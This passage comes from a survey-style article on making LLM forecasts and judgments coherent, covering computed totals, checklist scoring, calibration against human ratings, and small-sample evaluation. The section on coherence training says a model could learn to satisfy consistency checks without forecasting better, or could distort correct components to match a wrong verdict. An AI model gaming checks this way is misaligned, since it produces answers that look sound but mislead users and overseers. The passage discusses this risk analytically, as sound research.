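Forecasts became more consistent on whichever law the system enforced, but accuracy didn't reliably improve. Enforcing negation reduced accuracy, possibly because the model forecasts negated questions badly and averaging them in adds error. It also raised the average violation of the chain rule from 0.062 to 0.131. The small gains from paraphrases may come from ordinary averaging of several forecasts rather than from coherence. The number of model calls is another obstacle, since enforcing all ten laws once takes 49 calls per question and each further round multiplies that by 49.

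### Computing the total, or asking again

A program can also compute the verdict from the sub-judgments, so that the model never gives a separate verdict that could disagree with them. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a base probability, usually from a statistical model, and has the language model assign a multiplier to each further consideration. With a base probability of 0.30 (odds of 0.43) and multipliers of 1.5 and 0.8, the odds become 0.51 and the probability 0.34. Multiplying is correct only if the considerations are independent given the outcome. Otherwise, multiplying counts the overlapping evidence twice.

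On 37 events, the computed total had a Brier score of 0.0764, against 0.0815 when the model weighed the same considerations in prose. The sample is so small that changing the forecast for one event that didn't happen from 0.50 to 0.25 would produce the whole difference. Dropping the check for overlapping considerations worsened the score slightly more (to 0.0824) than letting the model do the weighing, which suggests that good components matter at least as much as exact arithmetic.

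In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 research and forecast three to five smaller questions for each of 500 questions, then gave the results to Gemini 3 Pro for its final forecast. The Brier score fell from 0.141 to 0.132, and the new forecasts scored better in 94.4% of resamples of the questions. But the smaller questions also added research, most of it two days more recent, so the gain may have nothing to do with combining sub-forecasts. Nobody checked whether the final forecasts followed from the sub-forecasts.

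### Separate criteria or one overall score

The usual computed total for text quality is a checklist score. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had three judge models rank 16 chatbots on 1,000 Brazilian Portuguese conversations. When each judge gave a single score from 1 to 10, the judges that differed most agreed on only 7 of the 16 ranks. When the judges instead answered about 13 yes-or-no questions per conversation and a program counted the yeses, agreement rose to 14 ranks, and to all 16 after the researchers removed poor questions.

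This result measures agreement among the judges, which could all be wrong together. All three used the same questions, which GPT-5.2 wrote after seeing answers from itself and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the chatbots in the ranking. Any advantage this gave those two would be the same for every judge. The researchers also used the same judges' verdicts on the same 16 chatbots to help decide which questions to remove.

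Comparisons with human ratings are less favourable to checklists. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 rate essays and judge how well texts followed instructions. Using simpler, separate criteria did not reliably bring the models' ratings closer to people's, and cautious ways of combining criteria tended to lower agreement. For essays, they ranked one above another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. A teacher could choose between an essay with 8 for argument and 5 for style and one with 6 for each, but this rule can't.

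Whether separate criteria help also depends on what they leave out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked models whether a reference text fully supported an answer, with incomplete answers counting as only partly supported. The model gave the final label itself in every version, so this tests the choice of components and not a computed total. On one dataset where half of the answers were incomplete, accuracy was:

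| Judge | Checks each claim in the answer | Judges the answer as a whole | Checks whether the answer covers each claim in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 85% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 72% | 93% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55% | 70% | 87% |

Checking every claim in an answer can't reveal what the answer omits. Zhang built the completeness labels mechanically, by cutting reference answers in half. When Zhang labelled 60 cases by hand, using a looser standard of completeness, checking claims worked better for every model than judging the answer as a whole. On another dataset, where the bad answers were common misconceptions, checking claims did at least as well as judging the whole answer.

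### Formulas trained on human ratings

If human ratings are available, they can determine how much each criterion should count. *LLM-Rubric*, a 2024 system that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes as foundational, trains a small network to use a model's answers on each criterion to predict what a particular human rater would say. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a simpler method that leaves the judge model unchanged. It uses one set of human-rated texts to fit a formula that predicts the human scores from the model's answers on each criterion, and a second set only to test the formula.

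The model's own verdict can be combined with its sub-judgments to predict human ratings. If the verdict gets a large weight, it contains useful information that the sub-judgments miss. A score that predicts human ratings will also reproduce people's biases, such as their liking for assertive texts.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), some attempts to fit even a straight-line rescaling of a judge's scores failed with only five human-rated items. Showing the judge human-rated examples in its prompt also helped more than rescaling did. With a few dozen ratings, equal weights are probably safer than fitted ones, for the reasons Dawes gave.

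Some improvement is possible without human ratings. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) dropped criteria on which several judge models often disagreed. On one benchmark, this raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the judges gave positive labels 56% to 63% of the time, while people did so only 47% of the time. Dropping the criteria that models disagree on can't fully remove leniency they share.

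### Training models to be coherent

Training a model with a penalty for incoherence can't by itself teach it which of its answers to change. In the rate-cut example, if the components 0.5 and 0.8 are correct, the verdict should be 0.4 instead of 0.2. The model can remove the contradiction by raising its verdict to 0.4. It can also keep the wrong verdict and lower from 0.8 to 0.4 its probability that prices rise after a cut. Either change reduces the penalty to zero.

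The second is worse than leaving the model alone. The verdict is still wrong, one component is now wrong as well, and the user no longer has the residual as a warning. The components would also appear to explain a verdict that was not derived from them.

The attempts so far give some reason to worry. Dragonevskiy's training against exploitable bets nearly eliminated incoherence but left the largest model almost certain about most items. The model that Somov and colleagues trained agreed with its own fact-checking lists much more often, but followed edited lists no more often than before. Training on the outcomes of real events is safer because it penalizes a wrong verdict even if the verdict matches its components. It also reduced violations overall in the one case described earlier.

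Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model repeatedly on its own adjusted forecasts, but they didn't try it. They warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better, and propose having an adversary look for checks the model will fail. Scoring the components against known answers during training would also help, as would keeping some checks out of training. If accurate components are available, a program can compute the total, so there is no need to train for coherence.

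### Choosing with a small labelled sample

Most users can choose by labeling some cases and counting how often each answer is correct. The cases should come from the task and model they actually use, because the better answer differed between Joy's two systems on the same texts, and between datasets for Zhang's judges.

1. **Fix the standard.** Decide what counts as a right answer before labelling, since Zhang's results changed with the meaning of "complete". Check the rule on a few expert answers, and average repeated answers to reduce noise.
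2. **Label about 100 random cases.** The people who label them shouldn't see either of the model's answers.
3. **Count the cases that decide the matter.** These are the ones where only the verdict is right or only the implied verdict is. Cases where both are right or both are wrong don't help. For scores and probabilities, count which answer is closer to the label or the outcome.
4. **Test the split.** Zhang used a sign test, which asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. A split of 21 to 9 would happen about 4% of the time, and a split of 8 to 2 about 11%.
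5. **Use the winner, if there is one.** If there isn't, label more cases or average the two answers. When the verdict has to be open to challenge, the implied verdict has the advantage that correcting a component changes it.
6. **Set a threshold for passing cases to a person.** Sort the labelled cases by residual and see whether the chosen answer is wrong more often where the residual is large.

Joy's counts suggest that 100 cases are enough to settle some choices but not others. For Jev on CLINC150, a typical sample of that size would contain about 27 deciding cases and favour the direct answer by 25 to 2. For Laya on TREC, where rebuilding gained only 5.6 points, it would favour the rebuilt answer by about 16 to 10. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so making this choice reliably would take several hundred labels.

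Passing the largest mismatches to a person does not always help. In Joy's data, the direct and rebuilt probabilities usually differed more when the direct answer was wrong, but for Jev on TREC they differed slightly less, so choosing cases this way would have been no better than choosing them at random. The labelled sample should also include cases without a mismatch, because a model can be coherent and wrong, and no threshold on the residual will catch those errors.

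A model that scores totals well may still score some individual criteria badly. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested whether a language model could replace one of several human raters of students' answers. For the total score, the best model did not lower the raters' agreement in any of the eight tasks. Models achieved this on 91 of 103 individual criteria, and the best set-up varied between tasks and criteria. If students will see the separate scores, each criterion needs its own check against human ratings.
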